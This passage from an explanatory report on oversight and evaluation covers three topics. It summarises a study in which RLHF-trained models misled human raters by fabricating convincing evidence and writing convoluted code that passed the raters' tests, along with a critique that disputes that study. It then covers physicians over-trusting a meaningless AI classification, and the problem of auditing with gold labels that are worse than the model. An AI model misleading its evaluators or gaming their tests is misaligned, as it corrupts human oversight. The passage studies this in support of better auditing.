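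After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, although hardly any more of them were correct. On questions the models got wrong both before and after training, people's approval of the wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models made up more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that still passed the raters' tests.

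Later work casts serious doubt on what caused these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy for the model to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. A forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, adds that Anthropic's Fable 5 found truncated inputs and possible errors in the training algorithm, though the post's author had not checked these findings.

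The 2024 figures therefore don't show how much ordinary training misleads people. They do suggest that a flawed reward can produce outputs that people misjudge, since the raters approved more of these wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The simpler effect in the table above doesn't depend on the disputed experiments, but its size has to be measured for each model.

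AI raters face the same pressure if developers train a model on their verdicts. An organisation can guard against this by using one group of evaluators only for audits, not for training. After each round of training, it should also measure again which evaluators judge better.

### Physicians who kept trusting a wrong classification

Audits and outcome data help only if someone uses them to change the assignment. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would notice from their own results that an AI's advice was worthless. In two experiments, 223 physicians (105 in one and 118 in the other) decided whether to give a fictitious drug to 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

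The classification meant nothing. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug was useless. Afterwards the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100:

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Barely sensitive" patients | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
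| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The physicians followed the classification and still believed in it after 60 outcomes. In the second experiment, they also believed that an ineffective drug worked. Only the first experiment measured opinions of AI, and physicians with a better opinion of it were not significantly more influenced.

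The physicians' own decisions had made the evidence harder to interpret. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients do without the drug. The treatment rates also imply that about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients recovered, compared with 48% of the others. The classification therefore seemed correct, although the difference arose entirely because the physicians had treated the "highly sensitive" patients more often. A router creates the same problem when it sends people only the items it predicts they will judge well, because they have no chance to do well on the others.

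This doesn't explain the second experiment, where recovery was equally common with and without the drug. There, the physicians may have remembered the many patients who recovered after treatment and paid less attention to those who recovered without it. Vinas and colleagues found that physicians who gave more doses rated the drug as more effective.

The study has no group that received the same labels from a human colleague and no group that received no labels, so it can't show how much of the effect is specific to AI. The physicians also knew nothing about the disease, so trusting an official-looking classification may have been sensible. The researchers acknowledge this, but point out that it does not justify the effectiveness ratings, which should have reflected the recoveries. The practical lesson for routing is to calculate error rates from complete records, including some randomly assigned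 items, instead of relying on evaluators to notice a bad assignment from experience.

### When the gold labels are worse than the model

All these checks need gold labels at some point, and specialists usually supply them. In the fact-checking study, the researchers reviewed some of the trained raters' labels by hand and found them very accurate. Relying on specialists works as long as they are clearly better than the evaluators under test.

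Suppose the AI rater has become more accurate than the specialists who set the gold labels. On 1,000 yes-or-no items, the specialists are wrong on 50 and the AI on 20. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about one item. The AI will then disagree with the gold label on 68 items, 19 because it is wrong and 49 because the specialists are. An audit would count all 68 as AI errors, although the AI is right on 72% of them.

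Human raters with similar training may make many of the same mistakes as the specialists. On those items they would agree with the gold label, and the audit would count the items as ones that the AI had kept but only people could judge correctly. A router trained on these labels would start sending such items to people, which would raise its measured accuracy but replace correct verdicts with wrong ones.

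The labels can also favour people more directly. In the galaxy data that Palomba and colleagues used, the gold label was the majority opinion of 30 people, and the "human expert" was one of those 30, picked at random. The expert's own answer therefore counted towards the gold label, yet the model still did better on most of the images.

Jain and colleagues expect reliable gold labels to become harder to collect as models improve, and suggest that some subjects, such as moral reasoning, may already lack them. They write that researchers may need new ways to obtain gold labels if nobody can tell whether an AI's ratings or an expert's are better.

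Some correct answers can be established without a specialist's verdict on the output. Running a program on enough tests can expose faults that no reviewer noticed, and the programming tasks in Wen and colleagues' study had an average of 34 tests each. Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, and planted faults are known in advance. Specialists can also re-examine the items on which they and the AI disagree, with more time and the evidence for both sides, but without knowing which verdict is whose. In the example above, they would re-examine 68 items instead of 1,000, though they would miss the one item on which both are wrong.

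These methods do not cover many of the most important questions in oversight. No test can settle whether a moral judgement is sound, and the harm from a bad plan may appear only years after someone approved it. If specialists and a more capable model still disagree about such a plan after seeing each other's reasons, auditors can record the disagreement but cannot determine which side should have judged the plan.
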